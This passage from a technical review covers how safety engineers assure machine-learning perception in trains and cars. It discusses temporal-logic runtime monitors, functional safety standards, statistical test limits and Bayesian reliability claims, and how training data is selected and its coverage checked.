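Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, propose a more general way to build checkers. Safety engineers write each requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about how measured quantities may change over time. One of their examples is

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

G means "always" and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point in the next 0.1 seconds". The formula therefore requires the detector's confidence to exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second whenever an object is a pedestrian less than 30 metres away. Software turns the formula into a small monitoring program, which runs beside the detector and checks its inputs and outputs. A violation triggers a fallback that engineers have verified separately, such as making a controlled stop, switching to a simpler backup, or slowing down and prompting the driver to take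 over.

Yang and Wang tested the idea on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while a pedestrian was within 30 metres ahead. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke this rule 31 times without any internal sign of a fault, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames as the car turned into low sun. The monitor raised the alarm because a nearby person the detector had been tracking had disappeared. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

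In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang attribute this to a missing rule and suggest adding one: if an object is truly a pedestrian, the detector must not call it a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it records what every object really is. A car on the road has no such record, so it would need a second way to recognise pedestrians, which is the original problem. The monitor is good at catching a detector that contradicts itself, but it can miss one that is consistently wrong, because consistent errors can satisfy every rule about the detector's own outputs.

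### Non-AI safety functions in the standards

International standards have long treated AI in safety functions with caution. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics on which many industries base their own, does not recommend AI at safety integrity level 2 or above on its four-level scale. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists the reasons, including that the behaviour of such software is hard to predict, understand and verify.

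ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is more detailed, though it provides information and imposes no requirements. One of the three uses it covers is a non-AI safety function that keeps AI-controlled equipment safe. Its control measures include mechanisms that detect problems and switch to another component, and supervision functions that constrain an AI system's behaviour to safe limits.

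The report also classifies AI by its role. At level A1, AI can make automated decisions inside a safety-related system. At level C, AI lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often a safety system has to act. At level D, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function so that it cannot affect it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a level D design, in which AI predicts for human operators how leaking hydrogen will spread, while an independent emergency shutdown system built on conventional logic performs the safety function.

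ISO and IEC are still developing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. The requirements and guidance cover non-AI safety functions for systems that use AI. The German standards body DIN lists the requirements as a project in *Artificial intelligence*, and it lists the guidance in the same way. The examples, in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, were a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), writing as head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expected that anyone who used AI in a safety function at that time would have to explain why they took the risk, and that engineers might one day have to explain why they had not used it.

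### What this leaves for the three methods

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that training data selection, explanation monitoring and variant-input comparison can sometimes mitigate hazards. Their examples come from decisions about people, such as loan applications. Developers who fear racial bias can delete race from the training data, but the network may find a substitute such as the applicant's postcode, so assigning race at random is better. They can also rerun an application with a different race and compare the decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby call these "admittedly weak" reasons to believe that a hazard is under control, but think they could justify modest confidence when combined with statistically valid testing. A checker could also reject any decision whose explanation breaks the lender's policy, although people can manipulate such explanations.

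For a train, modest confidence is too little, and the methods have a supporting role. Suppose that a person or heavy obstacle is in the train's path once in 10,000 hours, and that a conventional emergency backup fails to stop the train in one such case in 10,000. (These figures are invented, and that backup would be a hundred times more reliable than safe.trAIn's target for its whole system.) The rate of dangerous failures is then at most

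10⁻⁴ per hour × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

which is the looser of the two limits for the most critical railway functions. This holds even if the AI detector misses everybody. If the detector misses only one person in a hundred, the backup has to act about once in a million hours instead of once in 10,000. More foggy training images would make emergency braking rarer still, which passengers would appreciate, but the safety claim would stay at 10⁻⁸.

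An engineer who also counted the detector's 99% success to claim 10⁻¹⁰ would have to show that the detector and the backup do not tend to fail on the same people. The same caution applies to monitors built from explanations or variant inputs, because they depend on the learned component they check.

### When there is no simple checker

This view assumes that someone can build the external safeguard. The drone's checker needs only a position, and the KI-LOK shield needs only a map of signals, but no map shows where people will step onto a railway line. To check the detector's report of a clear track, a checker has to detect people itself, and a learned component does that job because nobody could write a rule for it.

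Additional sensors do not guarantee safety. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radar and laser sensors, and first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted her path.

A safe state may be equally hard to find. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a collision. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services.

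Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this, calling assured perception a neglected research problem and accepting that many systems will need some trust in learned components. They reply that a backup can work with a much less detailed picture of the world than the main system needs. A backup that brakes for any solid object does not have to tell a pedestrian from a cardboard box. Accidents have many causes, but in the last second there are few possible responses beyond braking and swerving. Such a backup would brake too often on its own, so the AI layers above it steer the vehicle away from situations that would trigger it. Designers could also fit several backups, each suited to narrow conditions such as motorway driving or dense traffic, with a verified detector to choose between them.

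Designers can also change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track instead of teaching it to share the road. Driverless metros already run on isolated track, but the regional train in the running example would first need its line fenced and its level crossings removed.

For that train, the reply depends on how far away the backup can detect a person. A train takes much longer to stop than a car, so a crude backup has to detect people from much farther away. If a conventional sensor can do that reliably, the critical claim can rest on the backup, and the learned detector's faults mostly affect comfort and punctuality. Otherwise, the backup will only slow the train before it hits the person, and the safety case has to rely partly on the learned detector.

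## The view that only a measured failure rate counts

The calculation for the train's emergency backup used an invented figure of one failure in 10,000 emergencies. In a real safety case, someone would have to show that the figure is true, and some engineers and statisticians think only measurement can do that. They argue that evidence supports a claim of at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours only if it puts an upper limit on the failure rate. A well-chosen dataset or a sensible attribution map may be a good sign, but neither provides such a limit.

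*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) made this case about ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers set them for the rest of the system. They also didn't find the numbers excessive. If a critical aircraft system fails catastrophically once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

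A trained network can have a failure rate even if it always produces the same output for the same input. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, that a program is either right or wrong on each input, but inputs arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order, so failures occur at random. The train detector's failure rate therefore depends on the weather and the people along the line as well as on the network.

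### How much testing a target needs

Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of a dangerous failure and that the trials are independent. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials, about e^(−np) for a small failure probability p, equals 5% when np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. After n trials without failure, the 95% upper limit on p is therefore about 3/n. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

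Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a system whose failure rate was above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This is different from a 95% chance that the system is good enough, which nobody can calculate without some view, formed before the test, of how good the system was likely to be.

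The same formula applies to operating hours if failures occur at a constant rate. To support a target of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, a railway needs about 30 million failure-free hours, which a single train running continuously would take about 3,400 years to accumulate. A thousand trains could do it in about three and a half years if they all ran the same software in representative conditions. For the strictest railway rate, one failure in a billion hours, the single train would need about 340,000 years.

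Modest targets are much easier to verify by testing. For safe.trAIn's target of at most one miss in a hundred, about 300 independent encounters without a miss would be enough. Testing is also easier when a safety function rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected wait for one failure when testing a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, if each test took a tenth of a second. The wait was 1.14 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one that handles one input a day. A detector that processes ten images a second is like the first system, though an emergency brake may be closer to the second.

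Both 1993 papers looked for an alternative to the long test and found none. One idea is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini found that, in test data from a command and control system, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testers first find the faults that cause frequent failures, and the remaining faults take longer and longer to appear.

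Another idea is to run several separately written versions of a program and let them vote. If two versions fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, they should fail together about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that the true figure could be once in ten million hours, and that a 100-year test would probably not reveal the difference.

### From a system target to a component requirement

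A machine-learning team needs a maximum failure rate for its own component, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* derives one for a component of an aircraft braking system. The system uses a camera to detect no-entry signs while the aircraft taxis, and it alerts the pilots. The pilots are also watching, so a faulty alert counts as a minor failure, tolerable up to once in 1,000 flight hours. The analysis divides this allowance among the parts of the system and accounts for two signs per flight, so the learned component may miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

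The component processes 12 images in the time available and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six of them. It therefore fails if it misses the sign in seven or more:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) mⁱ (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where m is the probability of missing the sign in one image and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The component just meets its target at m = 0.124, and the analysis sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. A detector can thus miss the sign in one image out of ten and still, on this calculation, miss only about one sign in 20,000.

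The calculation assumes that misses are independent, which is untrue for 12 consecutive images of one sign in the same fog. In the extreme case, the component misses a sign in all 12 images or in none, so a 10% miss rate per image becomes a 10% miss rate per sign, 500 times the target. The analysis notes this dependence. It uses the independence assumption to set the requirement, but also requires engineers to verify the component on realistic sequences of images.

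Under the 3/n rule, testing the target directly would take about 15,000 taxi operations past a sign without a miss. According to the analysis, estimating the miss rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points takes 26,393 independent samples. Filming 2,200 signs 12 times each would produce enough images, but they would not be independent.

### Using what engineers already know

The 3/n limit leaves out everything that engineers learned before the test. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updating it as results come in. When a test produces no failures, however, the updated distribution depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anybody can justify a complete prior.

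Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor only for a statement that he or she can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε". Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the claim. If θ is the assessor's initial confidence and p the limit to be shown, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of ε and the rest on a rate just above p. After n trials without failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then approximately

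θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to a claim that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States. An assessor with no prior evidence would need 275 million miles without a death to support the claim. One already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than a human would need 69 million, and one who was 10% confident would need 476 million. For the train, with its target of one failure in 10 million hours, the same levels of confidence would change the requirement from 30 million hours to 7.5 million or 52 million.

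So the saving depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning, which is again an argument from defence in depth. A good development process is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has met its target in all n of its past uses. If we assume no prior knowledge of the method, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it takes eight successes in a row to reach 90%. Each of the eight products would also need an operating record long enough to show that it had met its target.

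Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim, statistical model and set of observations. An assessor who reuses the prior for a different claim may be too optimistic without noticing.

### What the operating record leaves out

Operating records often lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should, but a log may record a failure without recording which kind it was.

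If the monitor never fails, the missing detail makes no difference. In one of their examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one wrong one. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who doesn't would ask for about a thousandth as many. The informed assessor needs more because a good monitor might almost never fail in that way, in which case the failure is strong evidence of a bad one. Poor records therefore make the monitor look better than it should, even to a cautious assessor. The remedy is to repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and keep the worst result.

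Their calculations assume that somebody has judged every decision correctly. This is hard when a monitor brakes and nothing happens, because an analyst has to simulate what would have happened without the braking. It is also hard when a train's detector misses a person who steps clear in time, because there may be no sign that the detector failed. If staff notice only half of the dangerous failures, the limit after n hours with none recorded is 6/n.

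A long run without failures can also mislead. When Salako and Muhammad allow for some doubt about whether the outcomes of successive decisions are independent, confidence in the monitor first rises as correct decisions accumulate, then falls towards zero. It falls because a long spell of easy conditions would explain the record just as well as a good monitor would.

### Retraining and lost test hours

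Suppose that the railway completes its 30 million hours of testing, then collects more foggy images and retrains the detector. Under the strict rule in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a test supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested, so the hours do not count for the retrained detector. This seems harsh if the new version is probably better, and conservative Bayesian inference allows the earlier hours to count in part.

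Zhao and colleagues work through the case of a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then receives a major update, such as a thoroughly retrained component. The number of further miles needed depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
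| 80% | about 170 million |

Being 99% confident, rather than certain, that the new version is no worse than the old requires another 19 million miles of driving. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. This is because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to be 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human, and can rely only on the weaker belief that the new version is no worse than the old.

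Engineers have good reason to doubt that a retrained detector is at least as good as the previous version, because the Europe's Rail detector became slightly worse at detecting people. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even in conventional software, an attempted repair can add a new fault, and that there is no limit to the harm the new fault might do. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar point about robots, where a net gain can hide failures in cases that the previous version handled. It recommends recording which checks engineers ran on each version and marking those checks as stale when the version changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) accepts targeted tests after minor changes, but not releasing an update merely because its average score has improved.

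A change of surroundings also reduces the value of old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged self-driving car moving from winter to summer operation. If we are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of more winter driving levels off. The paper leaves software changes for future work.

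Improving the data therefore conflicts with accumulating evidence. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends retraining on images that a monitor flagged as unsafe, since this should reduce dangerous errors in the long run. A railway that retrained every month would never have more than a month of operation on its current version, so it would do better to release its improvements rarely, in batches.

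### What credit the three methods can earn

On this view, training data selection gets no separate credit, because the test result already includes any benefit it brings. If training on more foggy images makes the detector safer, its failure rate falls and the new version is more likely to pass its test.

Variant-input comparisons cannot count as operating hours, because the 3/n limit needs independent trials from real use and a thousand darkened copies of one picture all show the same scene. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* proposes dividing the component's permitted error rate into a share for robustness failures and a share for other errors. That would give variant testing a numerical target, but engineers would have to know how often the tested alterations occur in service.

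A runtime monitor that checks explanations or compares variant inputs can justify more credit than training data selection. If the detector fails dangerously at rate r, and the monitor catches a share c of those failures in time for a safe response, the rate falls to r(1 − c). The 3/n rule also applies to c. A monitor that caught all of 30 independent dangerous failures from real use might still miss up to 10% of them, which would support a claim of a tenfold reduction. A detector good enough for a railway would take a very long time to produce 30 such failures, and failures that engineers provoke may be easier to catch. Engineers can instead test the detector and monitor as one system, but the measured rate then already includes the monitor's effect, so it cannot be counted again.

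The methods can also raise θ, the assessor's confidence before the test. Salako and Muhammad accept robustness analyses and evidence about development as grounds for this confidence, but leave the value of θ to structured expert judgement. Raising θ from 10% to 90% cuts the train's test from 52 million hours to 7.5 million. To justify that increase, the experts would need a record of earlier detectors built the same way, with known failure rates.

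### Infeasible tests and changing conditions

Bloomfield and Rushby, among others, object that hardly anyone can run these tests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. Civil aviation gave up on measured failure rates for software. According to its guidelines, no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, so they regulate how developers work instead. Airliners have flown on this basis for decades, which is probably the best argument against insisting on a measured rate, although the rules assume that engineers can read and trace the code.

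Littlewood and Strigini accept that very reliable software exists. They mention American telephone exchanges that reportedly kept to their limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that nobody can know a product is this reliable until it has been in use for a very long time, and that the difficulty of measuring a risk does not make it smaller. They would rather design the surrounding system so that the software needs only modest reliability. British nuclear guidance at the time allowed no claim for safety-critical software better than one failure in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free demands can support a claim at that level. An operator can also begin with a small fleet and expand it as evidence accumulates, which limits the early risk but does not shorten the test.

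Another objection is that future use may differ from the test. If a line has fog 1% of the time, 30 million hours of operation include 300,000 hours of fog. If no failures occur in those hours, the upper limit on the failure rate in fog is one per 100,000 hours. On a line with fog 10% of the time, the same record would support an overall limit of one failure per million hours, ten times the limit on the original line, even though the detector had not changed.

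Defenders of measurement reply that engineers can keep separate figures for each condition. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a framework that uses field data to estimate how reliable each component is in each situation and how uncertain that estimate is. An operator can therefore see where evidence is thin before moving a train to a foggier line. The operator could then deliberately collect extra hours in fog, provided that the analysis corrects for the oversampling.

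## Can training data be chosen to cover the dangerous cases?

Collecting extra hours in fog is one way of selecting data, and developers can similarly select the detector's training images before release. Engineers disagree about how much credit this should earn in a safety case. They need to know whether developers can work out in advance which images would cover the dangerous cases, and whether a detector trained on those images then handles such cases on the line.

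### From a hazard to a list of images

Starting from the hazard, engineers list the triggering conditions that could make the detector miss a person, such as fog, darkness, a long distance, an unusual posture or clothing that blends into the track bed. They then turn these into attributes of the operational design domain, each with a few values. A short version for the train might look like this:

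| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | clear, rain, snow, light fog, dense fog |
| Light | day, dusk, night with lamps, unlit night |
| Distance | under 100 m, 100 to 300 m, over 300 m |
| Posture | standing, walking, crouching, lying |
| Clothing | safety vest, pale, dark |

Next, the engineers set minimum counts. For test images, the 3/n rule gives a starting point: to show that the detector misses at most 1% of people in some condition, they need about 300 independent encounters without a miss. No such rule exists for training images. Developers usually add images of a condition until the detector stops improving. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, fit a curve to this effect for self-driving cars:

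gain(n) = a(1 − e^(−n/τ))

Here n is the number of added video clips of one kind, a is the largest gain those clips can give, and τ determines how quickly the gain levels off. After τ clips the model has 63% of the maximum gain, and after 3τ it has 95%. The values of a and τ come from small trial runs. A railway could use a curve like this, instead of picking a round number, to set its minimum number of fog clips, but the curve may flatten while the detector is still unsafe.

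A dataset can show a large number of people in only a few distinct situations. The railway dataset that Tagiew and colleagues filmed contains 33,556 marked people, but they come from one day's filming with actors, and neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. A requirement for 300 people in fog should therefore mean 300 separate encounters, with different people on different days.

Developers can plan some of the data collection. In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) design datasets for automated trucks and trams by listing the conditions the vehicle will meet, checking which of them existing recordings contain, and planning trips to record the rest. Public maps show where to find tram crossings and narrow junctions, and weather services help a little with fog and rain. Roadworks and the behaviour of other road users are harder to plan for, so a team has to record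 them when it encounters them. No railway could safely stage the worst combinations for the train, such as a person lying on the track in dense fog as a locomotive approaches, so developers have to simulate these or alter real images.

Annotators then mark the people in the images, and the developers check the result against the requirements. Paterson and colleagues use four criteria. Relevance means the images resemble what the vehicle's own camera will record where the vehicle will operate. Completeness means every class of object appears in the data under all the listed conditions. Balance means each class has enough examples. Accuracy means errors in recording, processing and labelling stay within stated limits. In their stop-sign example, one accuracy requirement is that the box contain the entire sign, even if something hides part of it.

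Finally, developers have to keep test data separate from training data. Paterson and colleagues use development data to build the model, internal test data to compare candidate versions, and verification data that stays independent of the development team until the end. Developers should split the data by recording rather than by frame, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. If frame 500 is in the training set and frame 501 is in the test set, the detector is tested on almost the same image it was trained on.

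### 720 combinations and 143 pairs

The attributes in the table have 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 720 combinations. Testing 300 encounters in each would take 216,000 encounters, most of them in conditions that hardly ever occur. Engineers can borrow a shortcut from software testing, pairwise coverage, which requires every value of each attribute to appear at least once with every value of every other attribute. The number of pairs is much smaller:

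(5×4) + (5×3) + (5×4) + (5×3) + (4×3) + (4×4) + (4×3) + (3×4) + (3×3) + (4×3) = 143

Each image contains ten pairs, because there are ten ways to choose two attributes out of five. Twenty well-chosen images can cover all 143 pairs. Fewer would not be enough, because weather and light alone form 20 pairs and each image can show only one of those pairs. A dataset of those 20 images has 100% pairwise coverage but no examples of the other 700 combinations of all five attributes, which are 97% of the total.

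The shortcut works well for ordinary software because many faults appear whenever two particular settings are combined, and a single test is enough to expose them. Neither condition can be relied on for a neural network. A person lying down in dense fog on an unlit night is a combination of three values. The table has 533 such triples, and twenty images can contain at most 200 of them. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a model learns from repetition, so one example of a combination may have no effect on its behaviour.

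A dataset can score almost perfectly on coverage and still have an important gap. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, trained a network to find railway track in camera images and found that the dataset contained 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, a pairwise coverage of 99.7%. But the labels mostly described things in the scene, such as roads, fences and people. The test images showed sunny, rainy and cloudy weather but no fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to all the test images, the overlap between the predicted and the true track fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

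A large dataset does not guarantee coverage either. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) studied a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided its inputs into small ranges of relative altitude, vertical speed and time to closest approach, then removed combinations that were impossible or harmless, which left 76,416. Data from their earlier simulations had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6%. The analysis lists the uncovered combinations, which developers can then simulate. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for correct behaviour, because a single example in each range does not show that the system works there.

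### Rare cases and the error estimate

A dataset can contain every condition and still have them in the wrong proportions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for data that is both complete and representative, meaning that it follows the distribution expected in service. In a companion paper, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose to measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

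D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) is the expected share of condition x in service and Q(x) is its share in the data. A perfect match scores 0. As a rough guide, a score between 0.05 and 0.15 is rated good and a score of 0.5 or more is rated a failure.

Suppose a railway line has fog 1% of the time. A dataset in which half the images show fog scores 0.64 and fails. A dataset with no fog scores 0.08, which is good. (To avoid dividing by zero, the method gives an empty category a share of one in a million.) Used alone, the measure would reject the dataset a safety engineer probably wants and accept the one that omits a dangerous condition. The full method then applies a separate completeness check, which would catch the missing fog. Still, developers who deliberately collect rare cases make their data less representative, and they have to correct for that when they estimate how often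 the detector fails.

The correction is to weight each condition's error by how often the condition really occurs:

E = Σ pᵢeᵢ

where pᵢ is the real share of condition i and eᵢ is the error rate in that condition. If the detector misses 10% of people in fog and 0.1% otherwise, a test set that is half fog gives a raw miss rate of 5.05%. The weighted rate is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.199%, so the raw figure is about 25 times too high. A test set without fog would give 0.1%, half the true rate.

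Over-sampling is still worthwhile because it makes the estimated miss rate in fog much more precise. A test on 10,000 people in natural proportions would include about 100 in fog, so a measured miss rate of 10% would have a standard error of 3 percentage points. With 5,000 people in fog, the standard error falls to 0.4 points. The railway should also report the miss rate in fog separately, because the overall rate hides it.

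The weights are only as accurate as the data used to set them. The final report of the *KI-LOK* project describes a model of the operating domain that assigns each kind of object a probability. These probabilities come from statistics where they exist, and otherwise from common sense checked against observations. If the line in the example has fog 5% of the time instead of 1%, the same detector's overall miss rate is 0.6%, three times the original estimate. The National Academies suggest training components so that the risk stays tolerable across a range of possible frequencies. Weighting also cannot correct a bias within a condition. If all 5,000 encounters in fog took place in one valley, the result may not hold for fog elsewhere.

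### Which images to label

Cameras record far more images than annotators can label, so developers need a rule for choosing which to label. The simplest is random selection, which yields mostly common conditions. If a dangerous combination appears in one image out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. However, the sample is representative, so error estimates from it need no weights. In stratified selection, developers list the conditions they want covered, group the images by condition and take a set number from each group. This includes the rare conditions they listed, but someone must first tag the images by weather, light and so on.

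Other rules use the network itself, such as uncertainty-based selection, which picks the images with the least certain predictions. Uncertainty is often measured by the entropy of the network's output probabilities, H = −Σ p ln p. With two possible answers, entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the network gives each a probability of 50%. This rule favours borderline cases, which often improve the network most, but passes over mistakes made with high confidence. If the network gives a 99% probability that the track is clear when somebody in a dark coat is lying on it, the entropy is only 0.06, and the image probably never reaches an annotator.

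Diversity-based selection picks images unlike those already chosen, usually by comparing the features that the network computes from them. It favours unusual scenes, but also pictures taken through a dirty lens. It also inherits the network's weaknesses. If the network computes nearly the same features for an empty foggy track and a foggy track with a person on it, the rule treats the two images as duplicates.

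Defect-based selection starts with a known type of failure. Sahu and Carlan apply it to test data. They choose a type of defect, collect or generate images that should provoke it, and check whether the network's performance drops. In their stop-sign example, artificial snow raised the share of missed signs from 3.3% to 32.6%. The method is good at finding the kinds of failure engineers already suspect. Because the test set is deliberately difficult, the 32.6% is not an estimate of how often a car would miss a sign. Sahu and Carlan say that the benefit for training has to be judged separately for each use.

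Dimlioglu and colleagues tested their own data selection method on a model that plans a car's path. They compared it, at the same budgets, with random, uncertainty-based and diversity-based selection, and with a method that sets the proportions of data from different cities. Their method groups clips by city, uses the curve described above to predict how much each group would improve the model, and keeps adding clips from the most useful group. It achieved a better score for following driving rules with up to 80% less data. They repeated most of the runs with three random starting points, which makes a lucky result less likely. However, the score combines nine measures, including comfort and lane keeping, so the method may neglect a rare hazard that hardly affects the total. The method works with any score, so a railway could use one based on how often the model misses people in fog.

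### What targeted data has achieved

*Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest recent improvement on dangerous cases, in a model from the dashcam company Nexar that predicts collisions from video. The first version did poorly on rare events such as animals crossing the road. Nexar ran it over millions of recorded drives and sent the clips it rated as risky to annotators. The company also searched an index of its recordings for footage to fill specific gaps, including animal crossings, fog and junctions at night. These two steps increased the training data from about 40,000 labelled videos to 178,500.

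On a test set of rare events, the model predicted 78.9% of animal incidents, up from 66.1%, and its false alarm rate for animals fell from 7.4% to 3.7%. It still missed about one in five animal incidents. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from choosing the right videos, because the company also more than quadrupled the amount of data and changed the training procedure. The search by topic was probably important, since a model can't flag an incident it doesn't recognise as risky.

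A fairer comparison holds the amount of data constant. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers adapted a model to new surroundings by adding a small number of images from those surroundings. Images chosen because they contained missing combinations of attributes produced higher accuracy than the same number chosen at random. This supports the idea behind coverage more directly than Nexar's result does, although accuracy does not measure danger.

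*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested a drone detector trained on a mixture of clear and artificially foggy images. At every brightness of fog tested, this detector did better than one trained without foggy images, but it did slightly worse under a clear sky. It still performed worse in fog than in clear conditions. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) retrained a standard detector on real images from difficult conditions. The largest gain, 32.73% on the usual detection score, came on residential streets in direct sunlight. Unlit motorways remained the worst setting for every model tested. One likely reason is that a camera records very little of a dark object on a dark road. If so, no choice of training images would help much.

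Targeted data sometimes has little effect. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) used an image generator to turn ordinary driving scenes into fog, rain, snow and night. The researchers discarded images with hallucinated content, keeping only 2,981 of 7,083 for fog. One detector trained on the enlarged dataset generally improved on real images in bad conditions, and its detection score for pedestrians at night and in rain rose by 0.07, but the overall improvement was "not substantial". In the pilot study by Lanus and colleagues, which used simpler kinds of machine learning, adding more data did not always correct the effects of unbalanced combinations, and imbalance sometimes even improved performance. Added data can also make a detector worse, as with the Europe's Rail detector, which lost some of its ability to find people.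 Developers therefore have to test each addition in every condition, including those they were not trying to improve.

### What practitioners asked for in 2023

A few years ago, the engineers who write these requirements were struggling with them. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* reports interviews with ten people who worked on critical uses of machine learning, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries, and identifies 17 challenges. Six of the ten described missing requirements for the variety of the data or missing criteria for when it was complete. One asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" An interviewee gave the example of a requirement that images contain a road, which doesn't specify the kind of road. Three were unsure what the operational design domain was, and the paper notes that the domain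 sometimes depended on the available data, which is the reverse of the procedure described above. Ten interviews cannot show how common these problems were, but the complaints were specific and plausible.

When the study appeared, AMLAS already offered a process for deriving data requirements from safety requirements, and ISO/PAS 8800 has since added one for cars. In its *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the German research organisation Fraunhofer tells developers to measure coverage where they can, for instance by dividing operating conditions into a grid and checking that every cell contains data. They should justify their target, and if they can't demonstrate coverage, they need a plan for handling new situations during operation, such as logging them. The two methods from Stefani and colleagues go further by calculating completeness and representativeness for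 an aviation system.

The engineer who asked about darkness would now have a procedure for choosing a figure and defending it to an assessor, but not the figure itself. According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA does not specify how to quantify completeness or representativeness. The National Academies still listed better tools for specifying data requirements as a research gap in 2025.

### Missing conditions and wrong labels

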